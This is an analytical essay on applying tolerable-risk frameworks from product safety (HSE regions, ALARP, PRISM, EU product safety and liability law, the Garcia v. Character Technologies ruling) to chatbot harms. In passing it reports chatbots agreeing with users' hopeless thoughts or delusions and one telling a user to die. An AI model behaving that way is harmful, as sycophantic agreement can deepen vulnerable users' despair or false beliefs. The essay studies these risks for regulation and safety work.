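# Applying tolerable-risk frameworks from product safety to conversational AI

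## What tolerable risk means and why the question arises for chatbots

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI says more than a billion people use ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, each week. They use it to write letters and code, and many also talk to it about their feelings. Some families allege, in lawsuits and elsewhere, that conversations with chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide. If some of these allegations are true, is the product's risk intolerable? If not, what would make it intolerable?

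Regulators have long had to decide which risks are tolerable in other fields. A *tolerable risk* is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that somebody assesses it, keeps it low and reviews it. When the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, electricity in the home was killing about 40 people a year in Britain, and people kept using it.

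The word "tolerable" came into British regulation through the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, concluded in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how the authorities regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and HSE did so two years later. It wrote them for the general public because it believed that the final judgement about a risk belongs to the people who have to bear it, not to experts alone. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to every hazard in HSE's remit.

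### Hazard, risk and the people exposed

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes between hazard and risk, which everyday English treats as the same thing. A *hazard* is something's intrinsic potential to cause harm, and a *risk* is the chance that someone suffers a particular harm because of it. A flammable liquid is always a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on how much of it a factory keeps, what sort of tank holds it, and who works nearby. The corresponding hazard in a chatbot is its capacity to produce text that makes a vulnerable person's state worse, for example by agreeing with a hopeless thought. The risk is the chance that it produces such text for someone in that state and that the person then comes to harm.

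ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. HSE's nuclear document defines it more strictly, as the probability that a stated event happens within a stated period or in a stated situation. By that definition, "chatbots are risky" does not state a risk, because it doesn't specify which event (a death, an episode of self-harm, a delusion), over what period, or to whom.

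The last of these makes an enormous difference to the numbers. *Individual risk* is the probability that one exposed person suffers a given harm in a given period. *Population risk* is the number of harms to expect among everyone exposed:

population risk = individual risk × number of people exposed

HSE put a person's risk of being killed by lightning at one in ten million a year and observed that people treat it as negligible. If a hypothetical chatbot with a billion users carried the same risk for each user, it would cause 100 deaths a year. That total would be a scandal, even though hardly anyone would change their habits because of the individual risk.

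Under *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024), a guide for the authorities that enforce product safety rules in Great Britain, officials rate the risk of a single consumer item and then adjust for the number in use. A risk rated low for one item is rated high once more than a million are in use. If each user counts as an item, OpenAI's total is a thousand times that threshold.

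An average can hide a much higher risk to a small group. HSE remarked that it would be meaningless to quote the national average risk of dying in a hang-glider, because most people never go near one. If the hundred deaths in the calculation above all fell among ten million users who were already unwell, those users' individual risk would be one in 100,000, a hundred times the average. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from HSE's directorate for hazardous installations, therefore calls for individual risk to be calculated for hypothetical people at greatest risk. With a chatbot, it is unclear who those people are. They could be everyone with an account, everyone who talks to it about their feelings, or everyone currently in crisis, and each group gives a different individual risk from the same deaths.

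### Safe, acceptable and tolerable

Standards committees define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still hurt people. Most people take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They prefer the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The European Union's general law on consumer products takes much the same approach. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a safe product as one that carries no risk in foreseeable use, or only the minimum risks that go with that use and are acceptable alongside a high level of protection. A parent who hears a company call its chatbot safe probably expects protection from every hazard, though the company may well mean only that the remaining risks are tolerable.

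ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, but HSE distinguishes them, and its usage is better for chatbots. HSE uses "accept" for taking a risk more or less as it stands, and "tolerate" for living with a risk for its benefits while monitoring it and reducing it where possible. Someone can therefore consistently think that ChatGPT is well worth having and that OpenAI owes its users a less dangerous version by next year. HSE is referring to the willingness of society as a whole to live with a risk, and it concedes that some people will have reservations about taking the risk or having others impose it on them.

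### Three criteria and three regions

Regulators decide whether a risk is tolerable using one of three "pure" criteria or a mixture of them, according to research that HSE drew on in 2001. HSE thought each criterion was inadequate on its own.

An *equity-based* criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, it sets a limit on individual risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. A regulator who must guarantee that limit for everyone often reasons from unrealistic worst cases, which overstates the risk, alarms people and achieves safety at disproportionate cost. For a chatbot, the worst case might be a person in acute crisis who talks to nobody else. A limit that protects that person under every assumption could require a company to end any conversation in which someone sounds sad.

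A *utility-based* criterion compares the benefit of a precaution with its cost, both in money. A regulator can favour safety by requiring the precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But the comparison leaves out some people's moral objections to certain hazards, and it sets no upper limit on risk. The lack of a limit matters especially at the scale of a chatbot. If a precaution slightly inconveniences each of a billion people, the total inconvenience can outweigh many deaths.

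A *technology-based* criterion is met if the operator uses state-of-the-art controls. It often neglects cost. HSE pointed out that, taken literally, it would require furniture manufacturers to keep their factories as clean as those that produce medicines. HSE did not raise the opposite problem, that the criterion may be too lax for a young technology. A company would meet it by using the best control available, even if that control is poor.

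HSE's solution was to use all three on a single scale, running from low to high, that covers both individual risk and *societal concern*, meaning public objection to a hazard that its average individual risk does not capture. The unacceptable region is at the top. HSE rules out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. The broadly acceptable region is at the bottom, where risks are about as small as those people consider trivial in daily life and a regulator would not usually demand further action. The tolerable region lies between them. People put up with risks there in the expectation that the operator has assessed them on the best scientific evidence, reviews them periodically and keeps them *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). ALARP requires the operator to reduce a risk until the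 sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, a duty familiar in English law since the Edwards case of 1949.

At the top of the scale, the equity criterion predominates and sets a maximum risk, which a comparison of costs and benefits does not. Lower down, the utility criterion predominates, so nobody has to spend without limit for a trivial gain. The technology criterion applies in every region, mostly as good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the risk estimates are. HSE suggests numerical boundaries between the regions only for risks of death, and it warns that the boundaries move with public expectations and differ between societies. The framework is still current. In June 2025 HSE was transferring it to web pages and did not intend to change its principles, although the guidelines for inspectors on ALARP were under review.

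The conditions for the tolerable region concern the operator's conduct as well as the size of the risk. A company that had never examined how its chatbot answers people in crisis would not meet those conditions, even if the risk later turned out to be tiny.

### Other traditions

In consumer-product risk assessment, officials describe the steps by which a product could injure someone, multiply the probabilities of those steps, and set the result against the severity of the injury. In US product liability, courts judge a design after the injury, often by the *risk-utility test*, which weighs the design's dangers against its usefulness and against safer alternatives. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted an older test, based on consumers' expectations, in favour of the risk-utility test. For medical devices,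 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks and whether it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients.

These traditions can judge the same product differently. Under the American rule quoted in New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the judgment depends on whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks. In the European Union, the existence of a less risky product is expressly not a reason to call a product dangerous. If either rule applies to chatbots at all, a company whose competitor's chatbot handles crises better faces more legal risk under the American one.

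### The harms at issue

The gravest harms that people attribute to chatbots are suicide and self-harm. The usual allegation is that the chatbot encouraged a person's despair or failed to steer them towards help. However, suicide has psychological, social and environmental causes. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* complains, with some justification, that news coverage often reduces these to a single explanation.

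Another alleged harm is delusion, in which someone comes to hold a false belief against all evidence and the chatbot strengthens it by agreeing. Dependence means relying on a chatbot so heavily that the rest of life suffers, for instance because it replaces friends or treatment. Chatbots are also accused of giving bad advice. *ChatGPT will see you now*, an article in Advocate, a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers and so unlikely to be neutral, objects that OpenAI markets a general conversational tool that nonetheless gives unauthorized medical advice on depression, anxiety and addiction.

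HSE's strict definition of risk fits harms that are definite events with a date, such as death, much better than it fits harms such as dependence, whose start nobody can date.

The harms arise with both *general-purpose chatbots*, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies build for any task, and *companion chatbots*, such as Replika and Character.AI, which companies build or market for ongoing personal relationships. The law scholar Henry Fraser argues that companion chatbots are not low risk, since many of their users are children and teenagers and some companies have marketed them to people who are lonely or have a mental illness.

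### How a chatbot differs from a kettle

A kettle can scald or electrocute people. Product assessors can evaluate these hazards by testing a few kettles of a given model. If one behaves much like the next, the results hold for the rest. Assessors can also estimate how often people use a kettle. PRISM contrasts the kettle with the blender, which exposes its owner to a similar shock hazard far less often.

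A chatbot composes each reply in response to what the user has written, so two people using the same chatbot may in effect be using quite different products. Fraser describes the output as unpredictable. A thousand harmless test conversations are some evidence that the next one will be harmless, but weaker evidence than a thousand sound kettles would give about the next kettle, particularly if the next conversation goes on for months.

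A company can also change its chatbot for every user overnight, so last month's test results may not apply to the current version. The European Union has partly anticipated this by including "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" in its list of things to consider when judging a product's safety. But updates can also deliver a repair to every user at once, whereas a defective kettle may stay in someone's home for years after a recall.

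Product safety has always had to allow for vulnerable consumers, and ISO/IEC include people whose mental condition puts them at greater risk. Chatbots also differ from most products in that some people turn to them out of despair. More than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional and mental health support, according to Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, and in the United States anxiety and depression are among the main things they want help with. Some of them were in danger before they used a chatbot, so deaths among users can't all be assumed to have been caused by the chatbot.

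A chatbot's benefit and harm come through the same conversation, and this feature fits the older methods worst. An engineer can insulate a kettle's handle without making the kettle any less useful. In a study of more than a thousand Replika users that Transformer describes, most called the chatbot a friend or confidant, and 30 said that it had helped them avoid suicide. Those 30 are under 3 per cent of the users, the reports are their own, and nobody knows what they would have done without the chatbot. But if even a few of them are right, the warmth that might deepen one user's dependence helped keep another alive. A company that makes its chatbot colder, or has it end the conversation at the first mention of death, may lower one risk and raise another. When a precaution at an industrial site shifts risk to other people, as when a factory stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of in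 bulk, HSE's rule is that the operator should offset the added risk against the benefit. A factory operator can at least work out who gains and who loses, which is harder with a chatbot because the same person may both gain and lose from a precaution at different times.

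## Whether a chatbot is a product and whether mental harm counts

Product safety law may not cover harm from a chatbot. A court or regulator may decide that the chatbot is a service or a form of speech rather than a product, or the law may not count what the user suffered as a harm. In either case, officials do not apply the limits and cost tests they use for products such as kettles, however large the risk is.

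### The EU's safety rules

The General Product Safety Regulation, the EU's general law on consumer products, has applied since 13 December 2024. It covers "any item" that companies supply to consumers, with a few exceptions, such as food and medicines, and its definition of a product does not mention software. Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, says there was a general consensus that the regulation was about physical goods and that software mattered only as a component that affected a physical product's safety. On that reading, the regulation would cover a talking doll with a chatbot inside but not ChatGPT.

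The Commission rejected that reading in answers to common questions in November 2024, and again in official guidance a year later. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) describes the definition as wide enough to cover tangible items, intangible items and mixtures of the two, and names chatbots as an example. But only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and the Commission reserves the right to argue for a different one there.

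Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, calls the inclusion of pure software questionable given the regulation's legislative history. The objection has some force, because the same legislators put the word "software" in the definition of a product when they rewrote the EU's rules on compensation for defective products in 2024. This suggests they would have named software in the safety regulation too if they had meant to cover it. On the other hand, the safety regulation's reference to products that learn and evolve fits a chatbot well, although it also fits physical products with built-in software, such as a self-learning thermostat.

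A company could also argue that its chatbot is a service, which the regulation does not cover. ChatGPT, for example, runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and users reach it over the internet. The regulation does cover products that people use in the course of a service, but the European Commission's examples are rented bicycles, gym machines and tattoo ink. These are little help in distinguishing software from a service.

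If the Commission is right, a chatbot company must analyse the risks of foreseeable use before release, with particular attention to vulnerable consumers. It must record every risk it identifies, however small, and what it did about each, and keep that record up to date for ten years. It must also report accidents to the national authorities. The Commission describes a reportable accident in one place as "caused by" a product and in another as "associated with" its use. The difference could decide whether a company has to report a suicide whose cause is in dispute, though it hardly matters when a phone charger explodes.

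### The EU's liability rules

The safety regulation mainly governs what companies must do to keep products safe. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, covers compensation for injured people and replaces a 1985 law. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that the company was careless.

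Software clearly counts as a product here, whether it is installed on the user's device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot is still covered if a company supplies it commercially. Open-source software that volunteers release outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial chatbot can be liable for its defects.

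Information, however, is not a product under the directive, so the contents of e-books and media files are excluded. This is a problem for chatbots, which are software whose output is information. The directive does not apply to an e-book that tells depressed readers nobody can help them, but if a chatbot writes the same sentence to a depressed user, a court has to decide whether the damage came from the information or from the way the software ran. The second answer seems better, because the directive's introductory notes make a manufacturer liable for harmful behaviour when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and a chatbot's behaviour consists almost entirely of what it writes.

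A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a defective companion chatbot would remain defective even with a notice that it is not a therapist.

The directive also makes a defect, and its role in the damage, easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that it had to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question. The legislators mention the General Product Safety Regulation as a source of such rules. If the European Commission is right about that regulation's scope, a bereaved family could use a breach of it to establish a presumption that the chatbot was defective, but if Taylor Wessing is right, there would be no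 breach. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely, and they don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can contest all of this.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026 (a correction moved the start one day earlier than in the original text). Chatbots already on sale by then stay under the 1985 law until the company substantially modifies them. Unless other product safety rules define that term, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. A routine correction would not meet that test, but a new model that makes a chatbot much more likely to agree with its users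 might.

Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, and many were behind. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. States cannot adopt generally stricter or looser rules, but some differences will remain. Finland and Sweden, for example, were proposing wording that might make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty.

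### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts decide what counts as a product mainly under state law. The best-known ruling on a chatbot concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused in her *Order* (2025), issued that May. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what happened.

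Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida's rule on defective products gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Earlier courts had generally declined to treat ideas, words and images as products, for instance in cases about a violent video game and the books for Dungeons & Dragons. They had split over whether social media platforms were products. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product because the plaintiff blamed the app for distracting a driver, not for any idea it conveyed.

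Conway drew the same distinction. Garcia complained about the app's content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained about its design, saying that it did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, had characters that imitated human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

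The distinction between design and expression works well for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what a character writes. It works less well for human mannerisms, which Conway listed under design but which reach the user as words on a screen, such as "Uhm". The hardest case is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. It looks like design because the company creates it in training, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes, so it also looks like expression. This tendency is also the feature that matters most in allegations about despair and delusion.

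Conway's reasoning suggests treating the harmful conversations as a matter of design, since she wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that reasoning is too broad, because everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design, so none of it would count as ideas.

The same connection between design and output can serve the defence. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that developers make expressive decisions when they code, train and fine-tune their models, so the output carries the developer's own expression. If so, the First Amendment might limit what a court can do about a model's training. Conway had said only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. FIRE's argument is more convincing for deliberate choices than for oversights.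 Training a chatbot to be even-handed about religion arguably expresses something, but it is hard to see what a company expresses by failing to notice that its chatbot agrees with hopeless users.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), Conway let the wrongful-death claim and several others proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The order is an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts may follow or ignore it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman raised the possibility that such early wins would give plaintiffs false hope, and that plaintiffs' lawyers would destroy the AI industry.

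Congress could settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and give injured people a federal right to sue.

### A delusion and a suicide

Even if a chatbot is a product, the law may not count its effect on a user as harm. In each of two hypothetical cases, a chatbot contributes to the outcome. In the first, a woman talks to a chatbot for months and becomes convinced that it is a conscious being with a mission for her. She stops working and spends her savings on the mission, but suffers no physical injury. In the second, a man with depression dies by suicide after a chatbot repeatedly agrees that his situation is hopeless.

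British officials using the *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* would have trouble assessing the woman's case. PRISM tells them that, in normal circumstances, they should not make psychological harm the focus of a harm scenario (the steps from hazard to injury), but should note it later, when they evaluate whether the public would tolerate the risk. In the guide's examples, the distress always follows a physical incident: someone escapes from a burning house, watches a child choke, or loses a pet in a fire. Because no such incident preceded the woman's delusion, the officials would have no scenario to rate, and the delusion would appear only as a remark in the evaluation, if they got that far.

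The man's death doesn't raise this problem, because any fatal harm has the highest severity. The officials can include his worsening despair as a step in the scenario, since they are supposed to consider how users foreseeably behave, but it then counts only as a cause of harm and not as a harm itself. This could badly distort the ratings. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users and each cause one death, but one also causes a thousand long delusions. Under the normal practice, the officials would give both the same risk rating.

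EU law is more favorable to the woman. The European Commission interprets product safety to include mental health, and says that a product's design should not endanger cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. The list doesn't mention delusion, but it only gives examples, and it would be hard to justify including poor sleep but not delusion. No diagnosis is needed, because the company has to assess the risk before anyone falls ill.

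A chatbot user who develops delusions would need a diagnosis to get compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive. The directive covers psychological damage only if it is a medically recognised condition, a medical professional has certified it, and it affects the person's general health and could require treatment. If a doctor diagnoses a delusional disorder, the user can claim for her treatment and lost earnings, and perhaps for lost savings, because the directive covers all material losses that result from the damage. If she never sees a doctor, she gets nothing, since financial loss alone does not trigger liability. This is a particular problem with delusional disorders because people who are certain of a false belief often see no reason to consult a doctor. Compensation for her suffering would depend on national law.

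The man's family would not need to prove psychological damage, because death counts by itself. They would still have to connect the death to a defect. Courts must presume that connection if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. They judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and few cases about chatbots have been decided, so the presumption won't help many families yet.

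### Whether to widen the idea of safety

PRISM follows common practice in putting physical injury first. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk of What?* that safety engineers have done so for decades, partly because physical harm is easy to observe and uncontroversial, and partly because older machines could cause little harm of any other kind. A chatbot can cause distress without physically injuring anyone, so they want engineers to count psychological harm in its own right, not only when it might lead to an accident. They point to a precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which defines harm as physical or psychological. They also think counting psychological harm has become more practical, because psychologists now have better data and tools for measuring distress.

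Their evidence that chatbots cause such harm is weaker than their argument for counting it. It consists partly of a news report of Google's Gemini telling a user to die, the allegations in Garcia's lawsuit, and a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of prompts. The group chose prompts on that subject and measured the replies, not their effects on anyone. But engineers need only a plausible way for a harm to happen to include it in a risk assessment. They then use the assessment to estimate how likely it is.

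Fearnley and colleagues would not widen safety to include systemic harms, such as discrimination or damage to democracy. These harms develop over years and depend on politics and economics, so engineers can't find them by testing a system's output. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that safety engineers couldn't do their job if they were responsible for every bad effect of AI. They would leave systemic harms to AI ethics, a broader field that includes safety.

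They set a very low threshold for psychological harm, though, defining it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including frustration, sadness and anger. They fear that a stricter definition, such as one requiring a diagnosis, would not reflect what users experience. They add that a low threshold for harm doesn't make every chatbot unsafe, because a product is unsafe only if its risk is unacceptable.

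This reply leaves all the hard judgments to whoever decides what is acceptable. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's billion weekly users gets frustrated with it, that is ten million harms a week under the definition. To compare that total with a single death, or with the woman's delusion, officials would need a severity scale for mental harm. Fearnley and colleagues offer a bow-tie diagram, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with controls in between. For an abusive reply, the controls might include adversarial testing before release and limits on how much someone can use the chatbot. The diagram is a sensible way to find precautions, but it divides psychological harms only into major and minor.

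A low threshold could also reward chatbots for agreeing with users, which is how a chatbot feeds a delusion. A chatbot will probably upset the woman if it tells her that it has no mission for her, or a user if it tells him that his business plan is going to fail. If assessors count each of these as a harm without weighing it against the good it does, a chatbot that agrees with everybody will have the best record.

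PRISM's severity levels could provide a better threshold. They depend largely on how long an injury or illness impairs someone's functioning and whether they need hospital care. For example, illness that normally requires a hospital stay and impairs functioning for more than six months belongs in the second-highest level. The examples under each level are all physical, but the criteria themselves are not limited to physical harm. If officials applied them to mental illness, they could rate a severe delusion alongside a broken hip and leave out ordinary frustration. They would miss some real suffering, such as a few wretched weeks after a companion chatbot changes its personality, but they could still note it at the evaluation stage, as they do now.

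## Numerical limits on risk

After officials decide that a chatbot counts as a product and that its effect on a user counts as harm, they must still decide how much harm to tolerate. British regulators have published numbers that can help, but the limits from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cover only death. A regulator who wanted a similar limit on severe delusions would have to develop one from scratch.

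### HSE's three figures

HSE separates its three regions of risk using one person's annual probability of death:

- 1 in 1,000 is the most that a worker should face.
- 1 in 10,000 is the most that a member of the public should face when others impose the risk for society's benefit.
- 1 in a million, for workers and the public alike, is the level below which a risk is broadly acceptable.

HSE based the figure for workers on the risks they already tolerated. In 1992, when it revised its document on nuclear power stations, it judged that a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Miners at the coalface and roofers were in that range, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then decided that a member of the public should face no more than a tenth of that risk from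 any one large plant. This limit happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic when more than 5,000 people a year died on the roads. It has not changed since, although the roads have become much safer.

The lowest figure, one in a million, reflects how little such a risk adds to the risks everyone already runs. A 20-year-old British man had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, so an extra one in a million would have raised that risk by roughly a tenth of a per cent.

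These limits therefore describe what people in Britain tolerated a generation ago. Basing them on that is reasonable, since HSE defines tolerability by society's willingness to live with a risk. But it makes the limits hard to apply to chatbots, because miners knew that mining was dangerous and earned a wage for it.

The public limit seems the better starting point for chatbot users, who aren't workers, although it may not fit them exactly. HSE meant it for people who have little choice about a risk, such as those who live near a chemical works, and nobody has to use a chatbot. People accept much higher risks when they choose them. By HSE's estimate, someone who climbs alone for five hours every weekend has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. But climbers know they could fall, while someone who turns to a chatbot for company probably has no idea that it might be dangerous, and would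 struggle to find a figure for the risk if they looked.

### Why the limits rarely decide a case

HSE warns that its figures are "merely guidelines" and that the upper limits "rarely bite". It derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and the risks in most industries are far lower. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and about 1 in 389,000 service sector workers died at work.

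An activity dangerous enough to reach a limit has usually provoked public objections already, and these often carry more weight than the number. People may also object when the risk is tiny. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at higher risk than the average. A company that didn't bother to test how its chatbot answers suicidal users would be in much the same position as those landlords.

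The upper limit is looser still for a product with a huge number of users. If each of 1.2 billion users had a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of dying because of a chatbot, it would kill about 120,000 people a year without exceeding the limit. HSE had in mind a power station or a chemical works, where perhaps a few thousand people live near enough to face close to the maximum risk. Among those people, the same limit allows less than one death a year.

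### Minimum endogenous mortality

Railway engineers have another way to derive a limit, called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). Global Railway Review describes it, alongside ALARP, as a way to judge whether an estimated risk is acceptable. HSE began with the riskiest ordinary jobs, whereas MEM begins with the safest people. Engineers take the age group with the lowest rate of death from technological causes, such as transport and machinery. This is children between 5 and 15, for whom the conventional figure is 2 deaths per 10,000 a year. A new system must not raise that rate significantly. Engineers assume that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so they allow each one a twentieth of the total:

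2 in 10,000 ÷ 20 = 1 in 100,000 a year

This limit is ten times stricter than HSE's public limit. It also suits chatbots in some ways, because many users of companion chatbots are children and because it accounts for a chatbot being only one of many things that could hurt them. But the number 20 is a convention. The reference rate also excludes illness and covers mainly accidents, so it is little help in deciding how much a product may add to the risk of suicide.

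The figure of 1 in 100,000 also appears elsewhere. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, wanted it as the limit for people living near such a plant. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for existing plants of every kind but adopted Barnes's figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE also advises against most new housing near a hazardous plant if the residents' risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. It applies different criteria to places such as schools, hospitals and old people's homes, where people are more vulnerable. These figures may match partly by coincidence, since regulators tend to choose powers of ten.

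HSE is strict about new housing because refusing permission for a house costs little compared with making an existing one safer. Similarly, a company loses less by holding back an unreleased chatbot than by withdrawing one that a billion people rely on. A regulator could reasonably set a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for new chatbots and a stricter limit for those aimed at teenagers.

### PRISM's tables

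HSE's limits concern a person's risk in a year. Officials who use *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* instead estimate the probability that one item will cause a given harm during its whole lifetime. They look up that probability and the severity of the harm in one table, then use another to adjust the rating for the number of items in use in the UK. For a harm that could be fatal, the two tables combine as follows:

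| Probability of fatal harm over the product's lifetime | Rating for one item | Rating with more than a million in use |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Medium | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | High | Serious |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Serious | Serious |

A Low rating stays Low up to 100,000 items and becomes Medium between 100,000 and a million. This adjustment makes sense for a toaster. If each of two million toasters has a lifetime probability of just under 1 in a million of causing a death, officials should expect almost two deaths.

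It makes less sense for a popular chatbot. The table stops at a million items, so officials would rate a chatbot with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a user as High, and do the same for one with a chance just under one in a million. They would expect almost a thousand times as many deaths from the second. They would also rate a 1 in 2,000 chance of a bruise as High. Officials could still use the tables to identify a Serious risk, but not to decide which of several High risks to deal with first.

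A chatbot's lifetime is also hard to define. A toaster eventually breaks, but someone might keep a chatbot account for ten years while the company replaces the underlying model every few months. Suppose the annual risk of death is 1 in 2 million. For a model that lasts six months, the lifetime probability is 1 in 4 million, which officials would rate Low for one user and High for more than a million. Over the ten years of the account, the probability is 1 in 200,000, and the ratings would rise to Medium and Serious.

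Neither rating would settle whether the risk is tolerable. Officials decide that afterwards, and no PRISM risk level makes a product illegal. The ratings mainly help officials choose a proportionate response to a product that breaks the rules. If vulnerable people face a higher risk, officials note it in their evaluation, but it doesn't usually change the product's overall rating. This could be a serious omission for chatbots if most of the deaths occur in a small group.

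The guide tells officials to repeat the calculation with other plausible probabilities when they are uncertain, as they often will be with a novel product. For a chatbot, the plausible range might well cover several rows of the table. The PRISM web page says the government's product safety office is monitoring how well the method works for emerging technologies. The method uses the same risk matrix as the EU's Safety Gate system, so EU officials may face similar difficulties.

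### One death per million users

A hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion users that causes one additional death a year for every million users would cause 1,200 additional deaths a year. Does it exceed HSE's limit?

The answer depends on how many people share the risk. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, give the formula that engineers use:

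individual risk = (N × F) ÷ P

N is the number of people who die in each event, F is the number of such events a year, and P is the number of people who share the risk. In one example, an accident kills six machine operators and four maintenance technicians. Although more operators die, each technician runs the higher risk, because the site employs 30 operators and only eight technicians. If the accident happens, a technician has a one in two chance of dying and an operator has a one in five chance.

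In the chatbot example, N is 1 and F is 1,200. If all 1.2 billion users share the risk equally, each has a one in a million chance of dying, which is on the boundary of the broadly acceptable region.

Now suppose that all the deaths occur among the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations, by OpenAI's estimate, contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Each of these 1.8 million people would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,500, which is more than six times the public limit and not far below the limit for workers. Sykora et al. explain in their work on railway structures that a person who faces an excessive individual risk is entitled to safety measures even if those measures fail a cost-benefit test.

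However, 0.15 per cent is a weekly share, and HSE's limits are annual. The calculation is right if the same 1.8 million people are in crisis all year. If a completely different 1.8 million are in crisis each week, the 1,200 deaths are spread over 93.6 million people, and each person's risk is about 1 in 78,000, which is within the limit. The actual number of people must be between these two figures, since some crises pass in days and others last for months. The risk equals the limit at 12 million people, who would spend an average of about eight weeks a year in crisis. If the average is longer, the deaths are spread over fewer people and the chatbot exceeds the limit.

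| Unit | Calculation | Risk of death | Position on HSE's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user, per year | 1,200 ÷ 1.2 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | Boundary of broadly acceptable |
| User in crisis, per year, if the same people are in crisis all year | 1,200 ÷ 1.8 million | 1 in 1,500 | Unacceptable |
| User in crisis, per year, if different people are in crisis each week | 1,200 ÷ 93.6 million | 1 in 78,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
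| Conversation, if each user has 200 a year | 1,200 ÷ 240 billion | 1 in 200 million | No limit exists |

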